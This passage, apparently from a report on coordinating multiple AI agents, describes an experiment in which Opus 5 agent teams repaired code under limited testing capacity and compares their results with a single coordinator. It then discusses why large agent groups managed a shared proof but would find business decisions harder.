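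Similar problems arose in an experiment on a shared software project, where four agents each had to repair a piece of code and add it to the project before a deadline, with too little testing capacity for all four. Teams of Opus 5 agents delivered 81% of the best possible value, while an Opus 5 coordinator delivered 92%. The teams did worse largely because they rarely put the most valuable repairs first. They reached 97% when they had a lead, a known order of priority and an early decision to drop the last repair. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the priorities.

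Much larger groups can succeed on a shared problem. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to produce its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Those agents could all work toward one proof, and a proof is either right or wrong. A group running a business would also have to agree on which products to drop and whose budget to cut. It would also deal with agents belonging to suppliers or competitors, and the owner can appoint a lead only for its own agents.
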